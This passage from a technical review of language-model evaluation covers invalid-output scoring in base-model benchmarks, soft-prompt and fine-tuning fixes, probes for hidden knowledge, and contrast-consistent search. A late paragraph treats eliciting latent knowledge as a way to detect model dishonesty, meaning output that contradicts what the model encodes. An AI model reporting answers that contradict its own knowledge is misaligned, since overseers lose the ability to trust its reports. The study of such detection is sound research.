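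A weak model may also be unable to use the help. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved at most 12% of the problems even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the final answer. Letting the stronger model influence each token avoids this limit, but it requires a suitable model with the same tokenizer. All three methods require a reliable worked solution to every problem, and such solutions are scarcest for the hardest benchmarks.

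## Does the model know the answer when its output is invalid?

A model that scores zero on GSM8K may be unable to solve the problems, or it may solve some of them and get no credit because the scoring program can't find the answers in its output. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll et al., 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart. Erkan's blog post about the paper gives an example. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. How many does Leigh have?

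A base model wrote that two dozen is 24, that twice 24 is 48, and that a third of 48 is 16, which is correct. It then repeated the question, answered "8", added an explanation that arrived at 16, and began the question again. The benchmark's answer format is four hash signs followed by the number, so a program that looks for the hash signs finds nothing. Taking the number after "Answer:" instead gives 8, and taking the last number in the text gives 2, from "2 dozen" in the repeated question.

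### How outputs fail

Four kinds of failure are common in base models:

| Failure | Example | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The model repeats a phrase until it reaches the token limit | Invalid output |
| Right answer in the wrong form | "It is Berlin" instead of four hash signs and "Berlin" | Invalid output |
| Running on | The model reaches 16 and then writes new questions and answers | Invalid output, or the answer to a later question |
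| Letter chosen by habit | The model picks A whatever the question is | A valid answer, right about a quarter of the time |

A better extraction rule can recover the answers about Berlin and the seashells because the model wrote them down. When an output contains no answer, there is nothing to extract, and the model may or may not know the answer.

When a model chooses a letter by habit, the output is still valid, so counting invalid outputs doesn't detect the problem. Bunn and colleagues list two possible sources of the habit. Some letters are more common than others in the pretraining text, and models may favor an option because of its place in the list. Instruction-tuned models often begin with a phrase such as "Yes, I can answer that question", and forcing them to give a letter immediately can change which one they choose.

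### What a strict score leaves open

A strict scorer counts every invalid output as wrong, so its result is a product of two numbers:

strict score = share of valid outputs × accuracy among the valid outputs

Suppose 10% of a checkpoint's outputs are valid and 80% of those are right. The strict score is 8%. The scorer has learned nothing about the other 90% of the questions. If the model knows none of those answers, it knows 8% in total, and if it knows all of them, it knows 98%. In general,

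strict score ≤ share of answers the model knows ≤ strict score + share of invalid outputs

The lower limit assumes that the model didn't guess. Some right answers on a multiple-choice test are luck, so the true share could be even lower.

The 80% may be a biased estimate because the valid outputs aren't a fair sample of the questions. It would be too high if the model gives a short, clean answer when it knows one and a long, rambling one when it doesn't. Hard mathematics problems also need long solutions, which are the most likely to hit the token limit. The 80% could instead be too low if the model's bare guesses are valid and its careful explanations aren't.

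The set of questions that get valid outputs also changes during training. Suppose the share of valid outputs rises from 10% to 60% between two checkpoints, while accuracy among them falls from 80% to 70%. The strict score, which counts invalid outputs as wrong, then rises from 8% to 42%. We can't tell from the change in either score whether the model knows more.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* contains a real case with nearly the same numbers. The study (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, with several styles of option labels. Dividing its accuracy by its share of valid outputs gives the last column (all figures in %):

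| Labels | Valid outputs | Strict score | Accuracy among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-case letters in brackets | 99.96 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Lower-case letters in brackets | 10.3 | 8.3 | 80.7 |
| Roman numerals in brackets | 55.4 | 46.0 | 83.0 |
| Lower-case letters with a colon | 80.1 | 52.5 | 65.5 |

With lower-case letters in brackets, the model's ability could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. The estimate with upper-case labels is about 75%. Accuracy among valid outputs is much closer to that figure than the strict score is, but it still varies from 66% to 83% for the same weights. Part of this variation may be because the labels affect what the model chooses as well as whether those choices can be read.

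### The same passages with and without options

Text models can lose just as many points. In the CoQA benchmark, a model reads a passage and a conversation about it, then gives the next answer. While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested base models on the original version, where the model writes a short answer, and on a multiple-choice version, where it picks a letter and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the wrong options. They made multiple-choice versions of five benchmarks because the lists of acceptable answers are often incomplete, so the scoring program marks some correct answers wrong.

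SQuAD, another of the five, also consists of questions about passages:

| Base model | CoQA, written answers | CoQA, options | SQuAD, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 74.1 | 96.4 | 94.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4 | 95.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 14.9 | 94.3 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.5 | 92.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.4 | 96.8 | 64.9 |

Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 83 points lower on CoQA when it has to write the answer instead of choosing from options, while Olmo 3 32B scores 22 points lower. Some drop is expected, because producing an answer is harder than recognizing one and the two versions use different measures. But the models are less than a point apart when given options, so difficulties that affect every model can't explain why Gemma drops 61 points more.

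Gemma writes good answers on SQuAD, so it can produce short answers from a passage, and a general fault in how the software ran the model is unlikely. Poor reading is also an unlikely cause, because Gemma 2 27B scores slightly higher than the smaller Gemma 2 9B when given answer options but 57 points lower when it has to write the answer.

The scores don't identify the cause, but the setup suggests one. The SQuAD prompt contains five solved examples. The CoQA prompt contains none apart from the earlier turns of the conversation, and the model may write up to 50 tokens. The program then calculates F1, a measure of how many words the response shares with the reference answer:

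F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the response + words in the reference)

If the reference has two words and the model writes exactly those two, F1 is 100%. If the model writes the same two words followed by 28 others, F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (30 + 2), or 12.5%. A model could answer every question correctly and still score about what Gemma did. Anyone with the outputs could check whether this happened by scoring only the first line of each.

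But the scores with options may be too high. According to *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, 49% of the questions in twelve benchmarks could be answered correctly from the options alone. Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses, but others come from clues in the wording. Gemma's 95.8 is therefore good evidence that its written score is far too low, but weaker evidence that it understands 95.8% of the questions.

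### Solved examples and stop signals

Researchers usually show a base model solved examples to get readable answers from it. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists of facts, does this too. Without the examples, a low score could reflect either missing knowledge or a misunderstood format. With them, the base models followed the required format moderately well, and their instruction-tuned versions did only slightly better. But the instruction-tuned models' answers were correct much more often, so format alone probably doesn't explain the remaining gap in correctness.

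Worked examples can elicit correct answers even when the model doesn't use the requested layout. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested the base version of Gemma 2 9B on sets of 50 questions. Three worked examples raised its accuracy by 20 to 54 points, but at most 22% of its responses had the numbered steps the researchers wanted. A scorer that required numbered steps would have missed most of the gain.

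Examples in the prompt don't help some weak models answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Bunn and colleagues found that OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, scored 24.7% on ARC-Easy with no examples and 24.4% with three, both at chance level.

Even when a model's answer is valid, it depends on how the question is worded. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) tested an early language model's knowledge of facts by having it fill in a blank in a sentence, using many different sentences for each type of fact. The best single sentence for each type retrieved 31.9% of the facts, a weighted combination of sentences retrieved 38.1%, and at least one sentence worked for 47.9%. The last figure includes some luck, because each extra sentence gives the model another chance to hit the right word, but a single wording clearly missed facts that the model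 could give.

Wording can also change which model looks better. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings of models under standard prompts with rankings in which each model had a prompt optimized for it. The study measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was below 0.5, although one comparison on MMLU reached 0.80.

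Even with better prompts, models can keep writing after they have answered. *Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called BOSE (Base model Oriented Systematic Evaluation), which combines solved examples with a stop signal. Each example begins with "Problem:", continues with a step-by-step solution and ends with the answer in a fixed form. The software stops the model as soon as it writes "Problem:" again. A similar rule for "Question:" would have cut off the seashell response right after the correct 16. For multiple-choice tests, BOSE uses sequence-based scoring.

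Luan and colleagues first measured whether scores rose more steadily during training, using the rank correlation between score and number of training tokens. Their method raised the average correlation across nine benchmarks from 0.42 to 0.55 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.57 to 0.65 for a 2-billion-parameter model. It did worst on Minerva Math, where the correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.09 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.20 for the larger. The researchers suggest that these problems were too hard for models of that size, so a prompt couldn't help.

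The BOSE paper also checks whether base models rank in the same order as their instruction-tuned versions. For six Llama models, BOSE raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.41 to 0.78 over six benchmarks. But six models make only 15 pairs. On CMath, a set of Chinese school problems, the rise from 0.47 to 0.87 means that 14 pairs were in the same order in both rankings instead of 11. The lower figures come from giving base models a prompt written for instruction-tuned ones. Most evaluators already use solved examples with base models, so BOSE's advantage over ordinary practice is probably smaller.

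### A judge that ignores the form

Evaluators can also score the unchanged output more leniently. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) scored each response twice. The first round counted any response outside the required format as wrong, while the second could count it as right if it contained the correct answer. The difference between the two scores is how much the model lost because of format alone.

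Erkan and colleagues measure knowledge and format-following separately. Knowledge accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, even if the answer is not in the required form. On open questions, a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. On multiple-choice tests, they compare the probabilities of the options. Format-following accuracy is the share of responses in the required form, whether right or wrong.

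For open questions, where knowledge accuracy and format-following accuracy describe the same responses, the strict score is at most the lower of the two and at least their sum minus 100%. If knowledge accuracy is 60% and format-following accuracy is 10%, the strict score is between 0% and 10%, so it is almost useless as a measure of knowledge. If format-following accuracy rises to 95%, the strict score is between 55% and 60%, and an ordinary extraction program gives nearly the same result as the judge.

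A judge that accepts a correct answer anywhere in the text can give too much credit. The seashell response contains 16, then 8, then 16 again. Crediting it seems fair because the model worked out 16 before generating the extra text, but the same rule could also credit a response that lists ten guesses. Longer responses have more chances to include the right answer.

The judge's instructions also matter. Erkan and colleagues checked theirs against examples validated by people. For the different task of rating toxic text, *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) found that a more detailed guideline raised one model's agreement with human raters from −0.40 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Recognizing a short factual answer is easier than rating toxicity, but a judge still needs checking before its verdicts are used to measure knowledge.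 Even a reliable judge can only recognize answers that the model wrote.

### Teaching the format before the test

Bunn and colleagues took the more direct approach of training the checkpoint to answer with letters before testing it. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on 32,000 multiple-choice examples over 1,000 steps, with a very low learning rate. The examples came from SciQ, a science benchmark; SWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene; or an equal mixture of both. They then tested the model with letters on other benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each.

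The last two rows of the table show the color task, which needs no outside knowledge (accuracy in %):

| Benchmark | Letters, before | Answer texts, before | Letters, after mixture | Letters, after SciQ | Letters, after SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 35.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.5 | 22.5 | 37.6 | 40.7 | 29.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.9 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
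| Social IQa | 33.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 45.6 |
| HellaSwag | 24.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 | 33.5 | 52.8 |
| PIQA | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| Colors, 4 options | 31 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Colors, 10 options | 9 | 97 | 85 | 99 | 15 |

Training on the mixture more than doubled OLMo-1B's letter score on ARC-Easy, bringing it 12 points above the model's score with answer texts. Bunn and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten checkpoints evenly spaced across pretraining. On ARC-Easy and Social IQa, the score after fine-tuning rose at every checkpoint, while the other scores stayed flat or fluctuated.

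The comparison with answer texts somewhat overstates the gain from fine-tuning. Bunn and colleagues used raw probabilities, without correcting for length or for how common a phrase is. On OpenBookQA, where such corrections matter a lot, this left the model's score at 22.5%, below chance, so some of the apparent gain there may come from a weak baseline.

PIQA is the exception to the overall improvement. The mixture raised the letter score by 11 points, but it was still 11 points below the score with answer texts, so it still understates what the fine-tuned model can do. The reason is unclear. It doesn't seem to be that PIQA has only two options per question while all the training examples had four, because the same model scored 100% on a color test with two options. Models can also do well on PIQA with letters, since Ettinger and colleagues measured 90.3% for Gemma 3 27B that way.

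### Did the examples teach only the format?

Bunn and colleagues present fine-tuning as a way to separate knowledge from format, but it seems to teach more than the format, because the subject of the examples affects the score. SciQ and SWAG both train the model to choose among four letters, yet OLMo-1B scored 58.3% on ARC-Easy after fine-tuning on SciQ and 35.3% after SWAG. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the 23-point gap.

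The gap on ARC-Easy may exist because the SciQ examples taught some science, or at least how to approach science questions, or because SWAG taught the format badly. The color tests support the second explanation, since the model trained on SWAG got only 67% with four options and 15% with ten, while the model trained on SciQ got nearly everything right. SWAG has scenes to continue rather than questions to answer, which may be why training on it to answer with letters carried over poorly. Format may therefore account for a good part of the gap.

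This explanation fails for HellaSwag. The model trained on SciQ scored 33.5% on it and the model trained on SWAG scored 52.8%, although the SciQ model was much better at connecting colors to letters. HellaSwag is a harder successor to SWAG, and practice at choosing plausible continuations evidently helps. The fine-tuning must therefore have taught something besides the use of letters, though not necessarily new facts. The model may have learned what the task requires, or which cues identify the wrong options.

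Bunn and colleagues also trained the final checkpoint on sets of 10 to 50,000 SWAG examples, and scores kept rising up to the largest set. This may be further evidence that the examples teach content, since a simple format should take few examples to learn. The gains could also come from less memorization, because every run lasted 1,562 steps of 32 examples, whatever the size of the set. A model with only ten examples saw each of them about 5,000 times and may have memorized them without learning a general rule. We can't tell from the curve how much each effect contributed to the later gains.

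This uncertainty matters less for ranking models, because a developer can give every model the same task training. It matters when the developer wants to know how much a particular checkpoint knew before that training.

### Ten vectors instead of new weights

Erkan and colleagues try to limit what the training can teach. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors placed in front of the question. They don't correspond to any words. The optimizer adjusts them as it would adjust weights, while the model itself stays frozen:

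input = [trained vectors; vectors of the question's tokens]

The method trains 10 vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from the benchmark's training set, then tests the model on other questions. With a typical 4,096 numbers per vector, the training adjusts 40,960 numbers, equal to about 0.0006% of the parameter count of a 7-billion-parameter model. It takes about a minute and a half.

The experiments covered seven models and seven datasets. Format-following accuracy rose to 90–100% after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tests and about 80 on open questions, which require more complicated formats. Knowledge accuracy stayed flat throughout. After training, the response to the seashell problem contained the same three calculations as before, then gave the hash signs and 16 and stopped. The soft prompt also improved format-following in models that had already been post-trained.

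This is better evidence than Bunn and colleagues have, because the researchers tracked knowledge separately as the format improved. But they chose 80 steps as the point where the model had learned the format and its knowledge hadn't yet risen, so the flat line partly reflects where they stopped. The generous judge may also hide a small gain. Before training, the model's long run-on responses have more chances to contain the right answer. Training shortens the responses, so if accuracy stays level, the model may have become slightly better at the questions.

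In other settings, trained vectors can convey much more than a layout. *Learning How to Ask* (2021) tuned soft prompts to retrieve facts from BERT, an early language model. Tuning from random vectors raised the larger version's accuracy by 47 points to 51.9%, about as high as tuning from meaningful sentences did. The vectors had to tell BERT which kind of fact to supply, such as a birthplace. Ten vectors and 80 steps leave less room for this but don't rule it out.

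On mathematics problems, the format of the response can change the answer. A model usually solves more problems when it writes out its calculations than when it gives a number immediately. If a soft prompt leads the model to show its steps, the model may get more problems right without having learned any mathematics, and it is hard to attribute the gain to either format or knowledge.

Erkan and colleagues also used soft prompts to rank base models. They counted the swaps of neighboring models needed to turn the base models' ranking into the ranking of the same models after post-training. Soft prompts gave the closest match. Without them, strict scores were near zero on many benchmarks, whether or not the prompt included three solved examples. The sorting program put tied models in alphabetical order, so some of the agreement under ordinary prompts was accidental. One ranking was about 11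 swaps away from the post-trained one. If that ranking included all seven models, a random order would average 10.5 swaps.

The comparison shows that soft prompts are better than strict scoring of outputs that are mostly invalid, but not that they are better than a judge. If knowledge accuracy stays flat during tuning, ranking the untuned models by it should work almost as well. Soft prompts would still be useful, because a simple program could then check the answers and developers wouldn't need to run a judge on every output.

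### Controls that could separate format from content

For answers given as letters, the cleanest test would be to teach the format with examples that contain no knowledge. An evaluator could fine-tune OLMo-1B on the color task, varying the layout and number of options, and then test it on ARC-Easy. If the model scored about 58%, the science content of SciQ wouldn't be needed to explain the gain. If it stayed near 35% despite using the letters perfectly, fine-tuning on SciQ must have taught the model more than the format.

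It would also help to score the answer texts again after the fine-tuning and compare the results question by question. If the training only teaches letters, the answer-text score shouldn't improve. OLMo-1B ranked the right text first on 46.1% of the ARC-Easy questions before training and chose the right letter on 57.9% afterwards, so it got at least 11.8% of the questions wrong by the first method and right by the second. Seeing all the options may have helped with some of these. A rise in the answer-text score on the same questions would suggest instead that the model learned more than how to use the letters.

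Placebo tests could detect other kinds of learning. An evaluator could give the same training to an untrained copy of the model. That copy has no knowledge to reveal, so any score above chance must come from the examples or from clues in the test. Giving the model only the answer options, without the questions, would show whether the training had taught it to exploit such clues. Questions about invented people and places could serve the same purpose, since no model can have learned the answers in pretraining.

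For open questions, one could train a soft prompt on the model's own answers, rewritten in the required form and kept whether they are right or wrong. These examples would teach the model the form without showing it which of its answers are correct. If this prompt worked as well as one trained on the official answers, the official answers would have added little beyond their form. If it worked less well, the result would be harder to interpret because, as the forum post *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* points out, a soft prompt's failure to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

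## Can a model hold knowledge that it never states?

Better prompts and format training help when a scoring program can't read a model's answer. But a checkpoint may write a readable but wrong answer. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it in a way that the question doesn't elicit. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a test of knowledge that doesn't depend on the model stating the answer, and the available tests can give different results.

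In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Criterion for knowing | Test | Result for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer when asked | Sample 1,000 answers | "Volvo Buses" never appears, and "BMW" has a probability of 76% |
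| Ranks it above false answers | Compare the probabilities of the answer texts | "BMW" comes first, and "Volvo" second with 1.2% |
| Recognizes it when shown | Ask whether a proposed answer is correct | "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both get 98% |
| Has it readable from its activations | Train a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones | "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" rank above all four wrong answers |
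| Shows it after light training | Fine-tune briefly on other questions | Not tested |

A user who wants the manufacturer would say that Gemma doesn't know it. A developer deciding whether the model needs more text about buses might conclude from the probe that Gemma does know it. But the probe's result may have a simpler explanation. The question contains the word "Volvo", so a probe that favored answers sharing a word with the question would also get it right.

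### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The bus question has two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of their text orders three of these pairs correctly, so K is 0.375. K is 0.625 when Gemma judges proposed answers and 1 when the probe scores them. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output.

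*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) uses a related measure, the rank of the correct next term in the model's whole vocabulary. The rank stays the same when a model becomes more or less confident without changing the order of its candidates, which helps when comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones. But a rank can make an unlikely answer look close to the top. In Gemma's list, "Volvo" comes right after "BMW", although it is about 60 times less likely.

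For the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. The probe gave a higher K than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the K from the best output-based score; the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as 40%.

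Asking the model to judge a proposed answer always gave the best output-based score. This worked especially well for Llama, which is why its gap is small. So asking a model to check an answer can reveal some knowledge that is missing from its direct answers.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Under a stricter test, which also required the correct answer to have a probability below 1%, the share was 7.2%. A random ranking would rarely put the correct answer first, since the models gave roughly 200 different wrong answers to a typical spouse question.

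However, the added answer comes from a database, while the others come from the model, which may have invented some of the names. A probe that preferred the names of real people could pick the right spouse without any information about the marriage.

### Giving the model the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But the first token is also a hint, just as someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris.

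For the control, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and swapped the first tokens of the answers. Each token was therefore the right start for one question and the wrong start for another, so a general preference for certain names would cancel out. They also matched the two starts by the probability the model had given them, and used only questions for which the right start wasn't among the model's likely outputs. The four models in this test continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60 to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

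The models therefore hold some information about answers they wouldn't have started to give on their own, but that information is weak for many questions. The same swap would also work for *Inside-Out*, since each correct spouse could serve as a wrong candidate in a question about someone else.

### Recognizing a fact before producing it

A model may also recognize a fact before it can produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. After every pass through the data, they tested generation by asking the models for the answer, and verification by asking them to accept the correct answer and reject a false one.

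Verification improved before generation in every model family. More training usually closed this generation-verification gap, though the gap never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. Developers can't find the gap by watching the training loss, because the loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

A single store of knowledge can explain the gap, because an association becomes strong enough for verification long before it is strong enough for generation. Suppose a disease has 1,000 possible cures, and a model gives the right one a probability of 5% and spreads the rest evenly over the others. It will name the right cure one time in 20. But the right cure is more than 50 times as likely as any single wrong one, so the model can easily pick it over a wrong one.

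When Davidson and colleagues continued training the model on unrelated facts, its ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while its ability to verify them declined more slowly and stayed higher. Loss on the original sentences rose as generation failed but did not show how much of the ability to verify remained.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models soon gave the new answer when asked, but when checking proposed answers, they accepted both the new and old ones. Accepting a statement may therefore show only that it appeared in the model's training data. Recognizing the correct answer is better evidence of knowledge when the false alternatives are equally familiar.

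These experiments added facts to finished models, so the order in which the two abilities appear during pretraining remains untested. Strong models show a similar difference on real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it got half of them right. It accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, but guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right.

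### Memorized word for word but out of reach

Light fine-tuning can fail to bring out even facts that a model has memorized almost perfectly. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, always in the same order: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models on these texts hundreds of times, until the models predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

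The models answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. They got 33% of the birth dates right, which come right after the name, so they averaged only about 5% on the other five facts. Larger models and more passes through the data didn't help. Fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place didn't help either, so forgetting during fine-tuning can't be the main cause of the low scores.

Varying the pretraining text did help:

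| Text about each person in pretraining | Correct answers after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five biographies with different wording but the same order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five biographies with different wording and different orders | 96.6 |

If the facts always appear in the same order, a model can predict the employer from everything before it, including the birth date and the university, but a question contains only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with probes. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could predict the employer with only about 2% accuracy until just before the employer appeared in the text. In the model trained on five varied biographies, a probe reached nearly 100% accuracy before the first fact, when the text had given little more than the name.

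They also made the facts accessible without rewriting every biography. When they mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. In another experiment, they added 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned on questions about those people only. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Web text describes well-known people in many ways, so real models probably have this problem mainly with rare facts.

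Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for unstated knowledge in much stronger models. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They count it as known if the model can answer four questions without that text. Two are in one direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two are in the reverse direction, such as which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

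The definitions account for part of this difference. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%.

Reasoning provides better evidence that the distinction between encoded and unencoded facts is real. With it, the reasoning models recalled 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed without it, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that looks hidden may often depend on context, so the right prompt could bring it out. Allen-Zhu and Li's models might also do better if they could recite the whole biography first, since the test required an immediate answer.

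### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

A probe may succeed because of what it learned from its own training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them.

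selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's success on the real task is weaker evidence about the language model because the network could learn almost any labeling.

Control tasks don't suit every method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used the language model itself as part of the probe and scored 74.5% on a control task with random labels. By that measure, the method was the least selective in the study, but the study's other tests suggested otherwise.

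For factual questions, the most direct way to keep a probe from memorizing the answers is to train and test it on different facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test questions. They chose training questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one, so that the probe would learn to compare answers rather than detect which questions the model tends to get wrong. The probe can't have memorized who makes the Volvo B58, but it may have learned a general shortcut, such as favoring answers that share words with the question.

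Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a suspected shortcut by shuffling the labels only among cases that share the feature it would exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this test on probes that might have relied on an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. The real probes beat the shuffled-label controls by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone can't explain their success.

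### Looking for truth without an answer key

Supervised probes also need people to label the right answers, which is impossible for questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They attached "Yes" and then "No" to the same question and recorded the model's activations for both versions. After removing the average difference between the two groups, they trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true:

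loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them toward 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method is called contrast-consistent search.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also added questions with wrong answers to the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

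Features other than truth can also meet the consistency rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any feature that divides the questions into two groups. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for questions with an odd number.

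The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probe's accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and in many training runs it perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

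They also point out that a simpler method worked 97 to 98% as well in the original experiments. It has no consistency rule and just finds the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. The original success therefore probably depended on truth being a prominent feature of those datasets. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also notes that the most prominent feature left after removing the "Yes" and "No" difference may not be knowledge.

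Christiano and colleagues (2021) named the wider problem "eliciting latent knowledge". One purpose of solving it is to detect dishonesty, which Farquhar and colleagues define as output that contradicts knowledge encoded in the model. Gemma's answer about the bus may have a more ordinary cause than dishonesty, since a model can represent a fact and still be unable to express it when asked. In that case, more varied training text or time to reason may help. UnifiedQA could often give the right answer but gave a wrong one after reading bad examples. That doesn't require intent to deceive, because a base model that continues a page of popular misconceptions with another misconception has predicted the text well. To show that a model's report differs from what it represents, a researcher has to find the right answer in the activations and show that the model treats it as true, because the activations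 may represent Alice's opinion just as clearly.

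## Do benchmark scores during pretraining predict the model after post-training?

Post-training can bring out knowledge that doesn't show in a base model's answers, and it can erase one checkpoint's lead over another. Few people use a base model as it is, so developers choose a checkpoint or data mix for the model it will produce after post-training. Tests during pretraining help with that choice only if their results still hold afterwards.

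Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then use preference training, which raises the probability of the better response in each of many pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for the good ones, for example when a program confirms that a math answer is correct.

### Which rankings survive fine-tuning?

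In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), Fan, Paparas and colleagues pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and tested it on 20 benchmarks before and after. For each benchmark, they correlated the nine accuracies before fine-tuning with the nine afterwards.

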